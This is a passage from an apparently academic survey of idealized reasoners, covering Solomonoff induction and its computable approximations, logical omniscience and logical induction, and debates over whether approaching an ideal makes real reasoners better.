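The second premise leads to the usual answer to uncomputability, which is to search for programs for a limited time and raise the limit as computers improve. Neth takes the resulting approximation to be a computable prior that obeys the probability rules, because a reasoner who broke them could be led into a guaranteed loss. The third premise then follows from Putnam's argument. The prior must give zero probability to the sequence built against it, because otherwise it would eventually assign high probability to each next bit, and it never does.

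Two simple computable priors illustrate the fourth premise. Anna gives every bit an even chance, whatever came before. Ben divides his credence equally between Anna's view and the hypothesis that every bit will be 0. If only 0s appear, Ben is 99.9 percent sure after ten of them that no 1 will ever come. Anna always gives that hypothesis probability zero, so each further 0 widens their disagreement. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that generalizes this. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to the two ending up in maximal disagreement on the same evidence.

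A defender must therefore choose between the exact universal prior and approximations to it. If she uses approximations, the choice of language may matter however much data she sees, and so may the choice of how to approximate a single universal prior. She could restore agreement by insisting that all acceptable approximations exclude the same things. But they would then jointly rule out some computable sequence before any data arrive, and the universal prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions. The exact prior preserves convergence, but nobody can use it to make a prediction.

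Neth considers the objection that the defender's real credences are those of a universal prior and that she uses the approximation only to calculate and report them, much as someone can write 3.14 for pi without adopting a different number. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if anyone could hold an uncomputable prior. He doubts that anyone can, because a physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable one, though he leaves open what it takes to have a particular prior.

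The comparison with pi supports his doubt. A program can calculate pi to any accuracy, so a person's readiness to add further digits shows which number she means. Suppose two people profess different universal priors but run the same approximation, on the same schedule for raising its limits. They will make identical predictions for as long as they live, so nothing in their conduct connects either of them with one uncomputable prior rather than the other. If a program sets the schedule, their entire practice is a computable predictor, with its own excluded sequence.

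*Realism about the external world* (2026) suggests keeping the exact prior but counting as the theory's predictions only those that hold for every universal machine, as theorems in algorithmic information theory do. One such prediction is that after enough 1s in a row, another 1 is very likely. This is consistent, but the number of 1s that counts as enough is undefined until someone chooses a machine. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any short sequence and any continuation of it, some universal machine favours that continuation. They recommend putting all relevant scientific knowledge in front of the new data, so that the sequence is never short. This reduces the influence of a machine chosen in advance, but a critic can still choose the machine after seeing the data, however long the sequence is. Dismissing the critic's machine as unnatural would require agreement on what makes a universal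 machine natural, which Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge is hard to reach.

### The content test

Neth assumes that we can at least tell what counts as an approximation to the universal prior, but Sterkenburg argues that any computable prediction method counts as one. For any such method, one can choose a universal machine and finite bounds that make it an approximation to Solomonoff's method.

The universal prior can be seen as a weighted average of predictors, each with a code name in the machine's language. A program with limited resources might approximate it by including only predictors whose names are at most ten bits long. But a language can be designed in which Laplace's rule has a one-bit name and every other predictor has a name longer than ten bits. The language is still universal, because every predictor has some name, but the approximation to its prior is just Laplace's rule,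 which never learns to predict 010101.... The same construction can reduce the approximation to a perverse predictor that predicts the rarer bit will come next.

This argument leads to the *content test*, which an ideal fails if every reasoner can be described as approximating it. The claim that real learners approximate Solomonoff induction fails because no learner could make it false. Sterkenburg applies the point to the idea that machine learning as a whole is advancing towards the universal prior, a description that would fit the field whatever methods it had produced.

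Perfect chess play passes the test because it fixes the correct result of every position. A tablebase can therefore identify a blunder, however the program works and whatever its designer says about it. Similarity in form is not enough, since any chess program can be described as a one-move search with its own way of valuing positions, and so resembles Shannon's full search. A universal prior provides no comparable standard for a finite sequence, because some universal machine will favour whichever bit the learner expected.

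Sterkenburg also asks whether researchers should try to approximate the universal prior, even if the description is empty. All universal priors learn every computable pattern, but no computable approximation does, however generous its limits, much as Norton's ellipsoids never acquire the cylinder's ratio of surface to volume. So researchers cannot use this property to rank the methods they could actually run. He says this leaves hardly more than the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

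Defenders would add that simpler hypotheses should get more weight, but this excludes no predictor until someone says which standards of simplicity are legitimate, because every predictor favours simple data by some standard. For example, a predictor that gives one string a probability of 1/8 and another 1/1,024 corresponds to a code that describes the first in three bits and the second in ten, so the first string is simpler by the standard of that code.

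A defender can pass the content test by naming a language and a set of limits before looking at the learner, because a claim like "This program predicts like the prior for that language, limited to programs of 30 bits and a million steps" might well be false. The choice of language then needs its own defence, which cannot come from the theorems about universal priors because they hold equally for every language. Sterkenburg expects any such defence to look like an argument for a particular *inductive bias*, the assumptions that let a learner succeed on some kinds of data and make it fail on others. He thinks researchers would do better to study those assumptions directly.

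He may understate the usefulness of one part of the theory. The bound of −log w(i) holds for any average of predictors, including small ones that a computer can run. A designer can use it to work out exactly how much she risks by adding a hypothesis. For example, the repair of Laplace's rule could add at most one bit of loss, and it reduced the loss on the first hundred bits of the alternating sequence by about 102 bits. This guidance doesn't require an uncomputable ideal.

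### Training networks on random programs

Some machine-learning researchers have tried to turn the universal prior into a training method. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict data generated by universal machines, with limits on the programs' length and running time. The weighted average over the programs has the lowest possible average log loss on such data, so training should push a network towards a limited version of the universal prior. They concluded that the data are valuable for this training and that networks can learn universal prediction strategies from them. This claim has content because they specified the machine and the limits.

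No real network reaches the minimum loss. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) considered a network whose expected total loss is η bits above that minimum. They squared the extra error in its predictions and summed it over the whole sequence. Averaged over all environments, weighted by prior probability, this sum is at most proportional to η. But in a single environment with prior probability w, it can be proportional to η/w, which is very large when w is small.

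Suppose an opening string has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in the training data. A network could predict as well as possible everywhere else but guess at random for the next ten million bits whenever it saw that string. This would raise its expected loss by at most 0.01 bits, yet in an environment that always starts with the string, the network would guess for ten million steps. Li and Teng think this helps to explain how language models can do very well on benchmarks and badly in rare situations. They also prove that if no environment is more than C times as likely in use as it was in training, the error is at most proportional to log C + Cη, which is a reason to add training data for important but rare tasks.

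These results define "approximately ideal" precisely, and they answer part of Sterkenburg's complaint, since a smaller η guarantees better average performance. But the average is over one prior. An environment that is rare for one universal machine may be common for another, so the guarantee doesn't cover the situations that matter unless the researchers chose a suitable machine.

Training also differs from the task Solomonoff described. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) notes that Solomonoff's theory concerns a single sequence, while a language model learns from many separate texts. Joining the texts end to end would add information that isn't in any of them, such as their order. Young proposes a learner that spreads its credence over many universal priors and updates this credence on each text. The learners that can be built this way turn out to be exactly Solomonoff's,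 so the new version fits the task better but leaves the choice of machine open. Young acknowledges that a poor choice can make the bounds on error arbitrarily large.

### Simplicity bias in neural networks

A different defence starts from neural networks that nobody designed with Solomonoff in mind. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 paper by Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis on networks that learn Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes or no. They gave untrained networks random parameters and recorded which function each one computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. A function's probability roughly followed 2<sup>−K̃</sup>, where K̃ measures how short a standard Lempel-Ziv compression method can make the function's list of outputs.

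The effect is large. With seven inputs, a function has 128 outputs, so there are 2<sup>128</sup> functions, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. If all were equally likely, nobody would ever see a random network that answered "no" to everything. Mingard and colleagues suggest that if real-world data are also mostly simple, this bias toward simple functions would help explain why large networks predict new cases well instead of just memorizing old ones. They treat the compression method as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and note that the bias qualitatively resembles Solomonoff induction, in which every hypothesis is possible but simpler ones are exponentially more likely.

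Sterkenburg accepts that the finding is interesting and may be important. But he objects to treating the networks' prior as a proxy for *the* universal prior, since there is no single one, and any computable prior is a proxy for some universal prior. He thinks the researchers have identified a particular inductive bias, which matches one type of compression, and that the next step is to find out which data it suits. The optimality theorems for universal priors don't help with that.

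Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity, so the networks' bias does not seem to be a quirk of one compression method. That is some evidence that the codes people actually use agree about which functions are simple. Such agreement would make the choice of language less arbitrary in practice than in theory. But this is an experimental finding about networks and compression programs, and the universal prior would have been compatible with the opposite result too.

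## Logical omniscience as an ideal of deductive reasoning

Solomonoff's learner knows what every program will output, however long a real computer would take to run it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) therefore treat his theory as an account of how a logically omniscient reasoner should predict. They distinguish two reasons why someone who knows which program a computer runs might be unsure of its output. She may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss that she didn't see. Or she may not have had time to work out the result, perhaps because it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. She can learn how the coin landed only by observation, but she can find the digit by thinking. A logically omniscient reasoner has no uncertainty of the second kind, which is called *logical uncertainty*.

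### Certainty about every theorem

In 1962 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed a model of knowledge based on possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. In this model, a person knows a claim if it is true in every world compatible with her information. If P entails Q, then Q is true in every world where P is true, so anyone who knows P also knows Q. She also knows every logical truth, because logical truths hold in all worlds. The model therefore makes her perfect at logic, although its definition of knowledge doesn't mention logical skill. Weaker rules cause similar problems. One such rule is that someone who knows a claim knows every logically equivalent claim. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) discusses this rule and examines what the corresponding rules imply about ignorance.

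The probability rules have the same effect, because they give every logical truth a credence of 1. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

The history of one large number shows how much this assumes. In 1644 Marin Mersenne listed 2<sup>67</sup> − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, as a prime. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that it is not prime, using a method that didn't reveal its factors. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole published them:

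2<sup>67</sup> − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Cole reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding his answer, but checking it by hand takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition. Every prime factor of the number he factored is one more than a multiple of 134, but trying only such candidates in order would still mean rejecting about 1.4 million before reaching the smaller factor. A logically omniscient agent who accepted the basic laws of arithmetic would have been certain of both factors from the start.

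Mathematicians don't yet know whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If the accepted axioms of mathematics settle the answer, a logically omniscient agent who believes the axioms would already know it and give "P equals NP" a credence of exactly 0 or 1.

### An agent with nothing left to deduce

In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, Parikh (2007) asks how anyone can learn something by deducing a conclusion that is already implicit in the premises, a problem he traces back to Plato. In the *Meno*, Socrates suggests that we don't learn anything this way. Parikh finds that answer unsatisfying, and he calls it absurd that someone who knows the axioms of arithmetic should thereby know all its theorems.

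Robert Stalnaker argued in 1991 that deductively omniscient agents have no use for reasoning, so agent models that assume omniscience distort any situation in which someone reasons. Ian Hacking had raised a related problem with probability theory in 1967. To fix it, he proposed a version of the theory in which a person must be certain of a logical truth only once she knows that it is one, and may know some premises without knowing everything that follows from them.

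These arguments lead to the *task test*, which a model passes if its perfect agent still faces the problem that the target capacity exists to solve. A shopper with unlimited money fails as a model of budgeting, because she never has to give up one thing to afford another. A frictionless block still slides, so it passes as a model of sliding. Logical omniscience fails as a model of deduction, because people deduce when they don't yet know the consequences of their premises, and a logically omniscient agent already knows them all.

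Someone who always succeeds at a task may no longer struggle with it, but she still has to do it. A perfect archer, for example, still has to aim, and we could learn about aiming from her. The omniscient agent's beliefs include the conclusions from the start, so the model contains no step at which the agent deduces them.

An agent model can fail this test even if real reasoners approach it in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that gives every sentence probability 0, searches through all possible proofs, and raises a sentence to probability 1 when it finds a proof. In the limit, this reasoner is certain of every theorem, just as an omniscient agent is. But it has no useful opinion about a sentence until it finds a proof. An excellent mathematician with unlimited time would eventually prove the same theorems, so comparing the two in the limit cannot show what makes her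 better at mathematics than the search.

### Old evidence

Omniscience also causes trouble for a theory of learning from observation. Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that scientists often support a new theory with facts they have known for a long time. Einstein's use of Mercury's orbit in 1915 is one of his examples. If e is the old evidence and T the new theory, Bayes' theorem gives

P(T given e) = P(T) × P(e given T) / P(e).

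Because the scientist already knows e, P(e) is 1. P(e given T) is then also 1, so P(T given e) equals P(T). On this account, the old evidence cannot support the new theory.

*Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Garber, 1983) traced the problem of old evidence to logical omniscience, since a logically omniscient agent could never discover, as Einstein did, that a new theory entails an old fact. Bayesians had usually accepted omniscience as a simplification needed for a theory of empirical learning. Garber replied that the simplification fails even for that purpose, because scientists learn from their data partly by working out what their theories imply. He also thought it absurd to call an agent irrational for not knowing the first prime after one million when we wouldn't call it irrational for not knowing how many books are in the Library of Congress.

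Garber's repair is to model one investigation at a time, using only the sentences that matter to it. "T entails e" becomes one of these sentences, and the model treats it as an unanalysed unit, like "it is raining". The probability rules then allow it any credence between 0 and 1. Garber added the condition that someone who is certain of both T and "T entails e" must also be certain of e, and proved that the freedom survives in nearly all cases. He gives an example in which e is already certain:

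| | T entails e | T does not entail e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| T is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

When the scientist learns that T entails e, she discards the right-hand column. Her credence in T rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

The repair makes such a rise possible but doesn't explain why it should happen. If the four entries were 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, the scientist would begin with the same credence of 0.4 in T and in the entailment. She would also satisfy Garber's condition, but learning that T entails e would lower her credence in T to 0.25. Garber left it to historical research to show that scientists' actual credences had the right pattern.

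Garber's scientist also has to know every truth that depends only on how "and", "or" and "not" combine her sentences. With 40 basic sentences, a truth table has about a trillion rows. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, complain that some attempts to avoid omniscience merely replace it with another logical idealization, and Garber's seems to be one of them. More importantly, his scientist learns that T entails e in the way she might learn that it is raining. The model represents her beliefs before and after she learns this, but not the weeks of calculation in between.

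### What an omniscient agent is good for

Some philosophers defend logical omniscience as a standard. David Christensen argued in 2004, and Declan Smithies in 2015, that ideal rationality can require something no human achieves. On this view, anyone who didn't know Cole's factors in 1902 fell short of perfect rationality, though nobody deserved blame.

Logical omniscience is a coherent standard for answers, but it is less helpful for judging how people reason before they have an answer. Suppose nobody has calculated a remote digit of pi. Ann gives each of the ten possibilities a credence of 10 percent, while Ben is certain, for no reason, that the digit is 7. If it is 7, Ben agrees with the omniscient agent and Ann doesn't. A defender of the ideal can reply that Ben holds the right belief on the wrong basis. That seems correct, but it means that Ann is the better reasoner by some standard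 other than agreement with the omniscient agent.

Yap (2014), in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, defends omniscience as part of a description instead. She compares models of logically omniscient agents to frictionless planes, which are unsuitable for studying some phenomena but appropriate for others. She argues that those who complain that such models are unrealistic misunderstand what the models are for.

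Assuming logical omniscience is harmless for studying some methods of sending secret messages but not others. Suppose a sender and a receiver privately toss a coin in advance. If it lands heads, the sender will transmit her true answer, yes or no. If it lands tails, she will transmit the opposite. An eavesdropper who thought both answers equally likely and then hears "yes" still gives each a credence of 50 percent, even if she knows every theorem of mathematics. Assuming that she is omniscient is even useful here, because a secret that is safe from her is safe from everyone. In RSA encryption, the receiver publishes the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can find the primes can read the messages. An omniscient eavesdropper reads them immediately, so a model with such an eavesdropper cannot explain why anyone would use RSA. Omniscience therefore passes the irrelevance test when we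 ask what information a message contains, but fails it when we ask what people can get out of the message.

Stalnaker's work suggests another defence: possible worlds measure the content of someone's beliefs, not her skill in using them. Schwarz develops this idea in a 2026 blog post, *Logical omniscience*. He notes that some apparent ignorance of logical truths is really ignorance about words. Someone who doesn't know what "dodecahedron" means may say that she doesn't know whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces. Other cases are harder to explain this way. Schwarz describes explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, or 9a + (a + b), and 9a is divisible by 3. She already knew each of these facts, and the explanation only helped her put them together. Similarly, a weak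 chess player who overlooks a checkmate in two moves knows the rule for every move involved.

Schwarz concludes that in the hard cases people have the information they need but have trouble accessing it. A theory of these failures would have to describe how people store information and retrieve it in the form they need. This diagnosis is plausible, and it means the omniscient agent can still serve as a measure of how much information a person has. But it also means that the agent is not a model of deduction, which largely consists of accessing information one already has.

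### Worlds where logic fails

One way to restore the task is to add *impossible worlds*, in which the laws of logic or arithmetic fail. A mathematician before 1903 could then give some credence to a world in which 193,707,721 does not divide 2<sup>67</sup> − 1. She would no longer know every theorem, because some theorems are false in some of her worlds.

Schwarz doubts that impossible worlds describe a reasoner's mistakes. He gives the example of overlooking a checkmate, and asks in which impossible situation his move would be safe. It can't be one where his opponent's bishop is unable to make the mating move, because he knew the bishop could move there. No other candidate seems any better.

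People have some logical ability but are not logically omniscient, and impossible worlds make it hard to represent both facts. If anything can be true in these worlds, someone can believe "it is cold and wet" without believing "it is cold". Requiring her to believe whatever follows from her beliefs in one easy step would make her omniscient again, because the requirement would also apply to each new conclusion, and a long proof is a series of easy steps.

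Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, respond by distinguishing what an agent believes from what she can infer. A competent agent need not already believe the easy consequences of her beliefs, but she can reach them in a few steps of reasoning. Skipper and Bjerring apply the idea to credences, so the probability rules bind an agent only as far as her limited resources let her reason. An agent who can take 500 simple steps could check Cole's multiplication but couldn't find the factors by trying 1.4 million candidates.

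This restores some deductive work to the model but does less to represent the search for a proof. If a conclusion counts as within reach whenever some chain of ten inferences leads to it, and a reasoner has 20 inferences to choose from at each step, there are about 10 trillion possible chains, and a person could spend her life trying the wrong ones. Schwarz raises a similar difficulty for models that divide a mind into separate stores of information. People can often combine two or three facts from different stores but not seven or eight, and the models he knows of don't explain this.

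*Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) also adds resources to a logic of knowledge. The logic distinguishes what someone could observe in principle from what she can observe with a given amount of time, memory or energy. These resources limit what evidence she can gather, but not her ability to work out what it implies.

Counting steps also leaves open what someone should believe before she has finished reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues make this objection to proposals like Hacking's, which suspend a probability rule until the reasoner has proved the relevant implication. A mathematician in 1890 knew that 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 had factors but not what they were. If she had ruled out every candidate below a million, she had some reason to expect the smaller factor to be large. None of these proposals determines how confident she should have been.

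### A market in theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the argument from guaranteed losses. In 1700, a reader who trusted Mersenne's claim that 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 is prime might have paid $90 for a bet that returned $100 if he was right. She would have lost $90 in every possible world, so by the usual argument she is irrational. But a bookmaker could have planned on this profit only by knowing that Mersenne was wrong. Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that a bookmaker can exploit a customer if he knows one logical fact that she doesn't, so only a logically omniscient customer is safe from all bookmakers. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no bookmaker who works efficiently can keep winning from her forever.

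"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's credences as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and each day the reasoner announces prices at which she will buy and sell. A slow *deductive process* publishes theorems. On day n, it might publish every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. A *trader* is a strategy for placing orders each day based on the prices. It is *efficient* if the time it needs to prepare its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It *exploits* the prices if its possible losses never exceed a fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible on a given day if it would result from some assignment of truth and falsehood to sentences that is consistent with the theorems published so far, judged only by the logic of "and", "or" and "not".

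Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader could buy one share every day. Once the proof appears, the trader's possible losses stop growing and it gains 50 cents a day, so it exploits the reasoner. If the prices of a claim and its denial don't add up to $1, a trader can also profit without knowing which is true.

A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. The limit on the traders' speed is adjustable, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) says the choice of a fixed power of n is not crucial to the definition.

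Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can generate such prices. The program works through a list of all efficient traders and stops each one before it can lose more than a set budget. It then merges their orders into those of one large trader, in which traders further down the list count for less. On day n, it searches for prices at which the large trader cannot gain more than 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The large trader's total gains therefore stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., or $1. The large trader contains a small copy of each efficient trader, so if any of them could exploit the prices, it could too. Because its gains are limited, no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

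The search also requires traders' orders to change smoothly with the prices. For example, the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today" is true and worth buying at any price below 50 cents, and false and worth selling at any other price. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price.

### Expecting theorems before their proofs

Many properties of good reasoning follow from this criterion, usually because a reasoner without them would lose money. The reasoner's prices must settle, since a trader could profit forever from a price that kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents. In the limit, the prices obey the probability rules, and every theorem costs $1. The mechanical reasoner that gives every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof reaches the same certainty about theorems. It isn't a logical inductor, because a trader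 could buy an unproved claim and its denial for nothing and collect $1 when a proof of either one appeared.

A logical inductor learns to assign high probabilities to theorems before anyone proves them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists, and the program takes longer to run as its input grows. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down but may take a very long time to verify. Even so, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1. If it kept falling noticeably short, a trader could profit by buying the sentences and waiting for the computations to finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

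Where efficient methods find no pattern, the prices reflect frequencies. If the late digits of pi are hard to predict, the price on day n of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" approaches 10 cents. This standard favors Ann over Ben, which comparison with an omniscient agent could not do. A trader that repeatedly bet against beliefs like Ben's would profit, whether or not he was right about one digit.

A logical inductor therefore passes the task test, because on every day there are theorems it hasn't seen proved, and it can do better or worse at judging them.

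### Guarantees without deadlines

Garrabrant and colleagues say that their program is impractical. It takes far too long to run, and how long depends heavily on the order in which it lists the traders. They also proved that, for any logical inductor, no program can calculate for every sentence and margin a day after which the sentence's price must stay within that margin of $1 if it is a theorem. With such a program, one could find out whether any sentence is a theorem by looking for a proof while checking the price against smaller and smaller margins. The price of a sentence that isn't a theorem settles below $1, so it would eventually be outside one of the margins after the day calculated for it. But for theories of arithmetic strong enough to describe computer programs, no program can tell which sentences are theorems.

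The criterion also allows any behaviour at the start. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices on the first million days with random numbers, the result would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only limited gains in a million days. So no finite record of a mathematician's opinions could show that she violates the criterion. "Good mathematicians are approximately logical inductors" fails the content test unless it comes with a claim about how soon they notice particular patterns.

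No computable method can learn everything a logically omniscient agent knows. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no such method can have limiting beliefs that are logically consistent and also approach certainty in every true statement of the form "all numbers have this property" as it checks more numbers. Their own method has consistent limiting beliefs, so it does not approach certainty in some of these true statements.

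A logical inductor also doesn't choose what to think about. It assigns probabilities to more and more sentences, whereas Cole chose to spend his Sundays on one number. Garrabrant and colleagues leave that choice outside their theory, and they call the case of old evidence interesting but unclear.

In *Against strong bayesianism*, Ngo doubts that an ideal which resembles thinking only in the infinite limit can teach us much about thinking. This doubt applies in part to logical induction. It escapes the objection that the ideal never faces the reasoner's problem, because the program is computable, holds finitely many opinions on any day, and learns to trust a pattern before proving it, as mathematicians recognizably do. But it gets its ideas by listing every efficient strategy, and it finds each day's prices by trying sets of candidates until one works. We learn no more from it than from Solomonoff's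 learner about how a mathematician comes up with a few promising ideas. Garrabrant and colleagues accept the comparison, saying that their algorithm should be measured against Solomonoff's theory rather than practical methods. They hope that its way of combining many small critics will eventually inspire usable programs.

They also expected logical inductors to replace omniscient agents in theoretical work such as game theory. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes such a use in some models of cooperation, where two programs can read each other's code and each cooperates only if it can prove, within a fixed search limit, that the other will too. Such a program either finds the proof or doesn't, whereas a logical inductor could assign a probability to "my opponent cooperates" and revise it as the search continues. The known algorithm's reliance on brute force doesn't matter for this purpose,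 because the theorems hold for any probabilities that meet the logical induction criterion, however a program computes them. But a program that has to choose its move today can't rely on the theorems, because they don't specify when its probabilities will become accurate.

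## Whether coming closer to an ideal makes a reasoner better

Someone who defends a perfect agent can concede that it describes nobody and still keep it as a standard. Nobody has ever played 18 holes of golf in 18 strokes, but 18 is still the perfect score. Christensen and Smithies defend logical omniscience this way, and the same argument would cover every other idealized agent. No discovery about human limits can refute this defence. But the perfect score is useful to golfers because scores closer to it are better, as 80 is better than 81. It is much less clear that reasoners improve as they come closer to perfection.

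### Carr's case for perfect standards

In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr (2022) answers three complaints about theories of perfectly rational belief. The first is that these theories change the subject, because we ordinarily call many people rational, but nobody is rational by the theories' standards. The second is that they demand the impossible, although "ought" seems to imply "can". The third is that they are pointless, since a standard that everyone fails doesn't separate careful thinkers from conspiracy theorists.

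Carr starts from how people ordinarily use "ought". Suppose Kerry's library books are due at 6:00. She ought to return them by then. But it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, so she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. These statements don't conflict. Both rely on the library's ranking of better and worse conduct, but only the second treats Kerry's distance from the library as fixed. Carr thinks judgments about belief work the same way. A believer ought never to lose evidence, but if she has forgotten some, her credences ought to fit what she remembers. Theories of ideal belief treat no mental limits as fixed, while theories for ordinary people treat some as fixed. Because both use the same ranking, they share a subject, and the ideal can apply to people who can't meet it.

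This leaves the complaint that the top of the ranking is useless. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about theories of perfect justice, arguing that a hiker can compare two mountains without knowing which is the tallest in the world. Carr replies that only the top of the ranking is independent of convention and context. She imagines a mathematician who jumps from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares (7 is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1, for example). His inference can never lead from truth to falsehood, yet most people would call it a lucky guess. Drawing on the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci, Carr traces this judgment to our need to trust what others tell us. A community can check only a few simple rules of inference, so it approves a small set and condemns the rest, though a different set might have served as well. It also has to decide which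 limits to excuse. We excuse people for having a limited memory but not for overrating their driving, although both are very common and people can reduce both with effort.

Even if Carr is right about this, it doesn't follow that the imperfect believer nearer to perfection is the better one. She rejects that idea herself, writing that "second-best need not be what's quantitatively closest to best". The mathematician who leaps to the theorem is closer to omniscience than a colleague who suspends judgment, but by ordinary standards he reasons worse. Carr gives the perfect agent a place in the theory of rationality as the limit our conventions would approach if our mental limitations disappeared, but she does not show that a person with those limitations gains by moving towards it.

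### Coherent rules that work badly

Robin McKenna argued in the 2023 book *Non-Ideal Epistemology* that theories of perfect reasoners may give real ones no useful guidance. Karlan, in *On non-ideal individual epistemology*, uses this point to argue against the advice to get as close to the ideal as possible. A person who tried to follow the ideal rules on a hard problem would often end up with no answer. For example, a juror who tried to assign a credence to every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts would run out of time. She can know in advance that this would happen and that a rule of thumb would probably serve her better. Karlan adds that a perfectly rational adviser who wanted her to learn the truth would not recommend the ideal rules.

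The argument is sound, but it applies only to people who try to follow the ideal and fail. A juror who runs out of time while attempting the ideal calculation has not come closer to the ideal. Someone defending her can say that she should use whatever method brings her closest, even if it looks nothing like that calculation.

This reply doesn't apply to the people Thorstad describes in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, because they succeed in becoming more coherent but do worse. One is a buyer choosing among three cars.

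| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

Suppose she chooses the safer car when prices differ by less than $1,000 and the cheaper car otherwise. She prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A because C is $1,200 cheaper. No assignment of utilities can represent these circular preferences. She could avoid such circles by always buying the cheaper car and considering safety only when prices are equal, but she would then buy a one-star car instead of a four-star car to save a dollar.

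Thorstad finds the same pattern in judgments of fact. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person can go through a list of clues, such as having an airport, and stop at the first one that favours either city. Waiting until one city is two clues ahead is probably more accurate, but it can lead her to judge that A is larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A. People who switch between several methods, each suited to different problems, also risk contradicting themselves in ways that people with a single method don't. Thorstad claims only that this tradeoff between accuracy and coherence is common, not that it always occurs.

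The car buyer could have both. If she counts each star as worth $500, the cars have effective prices of $17,000, $17,350 and $17,300, so she buys A and her preferences are never circular. But she has to decide what a star is worth to her, and then do the same for comfort and every other feature she cares about. The harm came from achieving coherence by the easiest route, which a busy person is likely to take, rather than from coherence itself.

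### Simplifications inside a standard

Calling a model a standard also does not justify all of its assumptions. Mark Colyvan argued in 2013 that many supposed norms of rationality are simplifications that make theorizing easier, like the assumption in fluid mechanics that water cannot be compressed. Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, develops this view. A Bayesian model may assume that a believer never ranks A above B, B above C and C above A in probability, because the modeller thinks that nobody should. It may also assume that she has an exact credence in every claim, because the mathematics requires one. Roussos calls both assumptions idealizations, but only the first is a requirement on real people. He adds presumed normativity to Musgrave's three kinds of justification, so a modeller can defend a false assumption by arguing that people ought to satisfy it.

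Roussos thinks it is worse to treat a Bayesian model as a literal theory of what rationality demands. Each of the model's consequences would then be a demand too, and mathematicians would have been irrational for not knowing whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true. Carr accepts such consequences because she thinks ideal norms are genuine norms for humans. Roussos would let a modeller treat omniscience as a by-product of the mathematics. The disagreement matters for testing because people's failure to be omniscient may count against a model meant as a simplification, but not against one meant as a norm.

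The relaxation test therefore applies to the simplifications inside a standard, and Roussos gives an example from the theory of voting. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so majority rule gives no consistent ranking. If all rankings are equally likely, this happens about 5.6 percent of the time with three voters and almost 8.8 percent of the time with a very large electorate. William Gehrlein's 1983 simulations showed the risk growing with the number of voters, which raised concern that democracy might be irrational. The assumption that all rankings are equally likely was only a simplification, unlike the democratic norm that voters may have any ranking. Christian List later proved that with suitable departures from equal likelihood, however slight, the risk vanishes as the electorate grows.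 For example, if each voter has a 51 percent chance of preferring A to B, and the same chance of preferring B to C and A to C, the majorities among 100,000 voters will almost certainly follow the order A, B, C.

Such checks are rarely this clean, and Roussos is pessimistic about removing simplifications one by one. He asks modellers to supply a *key*, a term he takes from Roman Frigg and James Nguyen for something like the legend of a map. A key specifies which features of the model are requirements. For instance, a person who thinks A is more likely than B and B more likely than C may have no opinion about how A compares with C. She seems irrational by the standard of a model with complete credences. With a suitable key, the model requires only that she not rank C above A if she does form an opinion.

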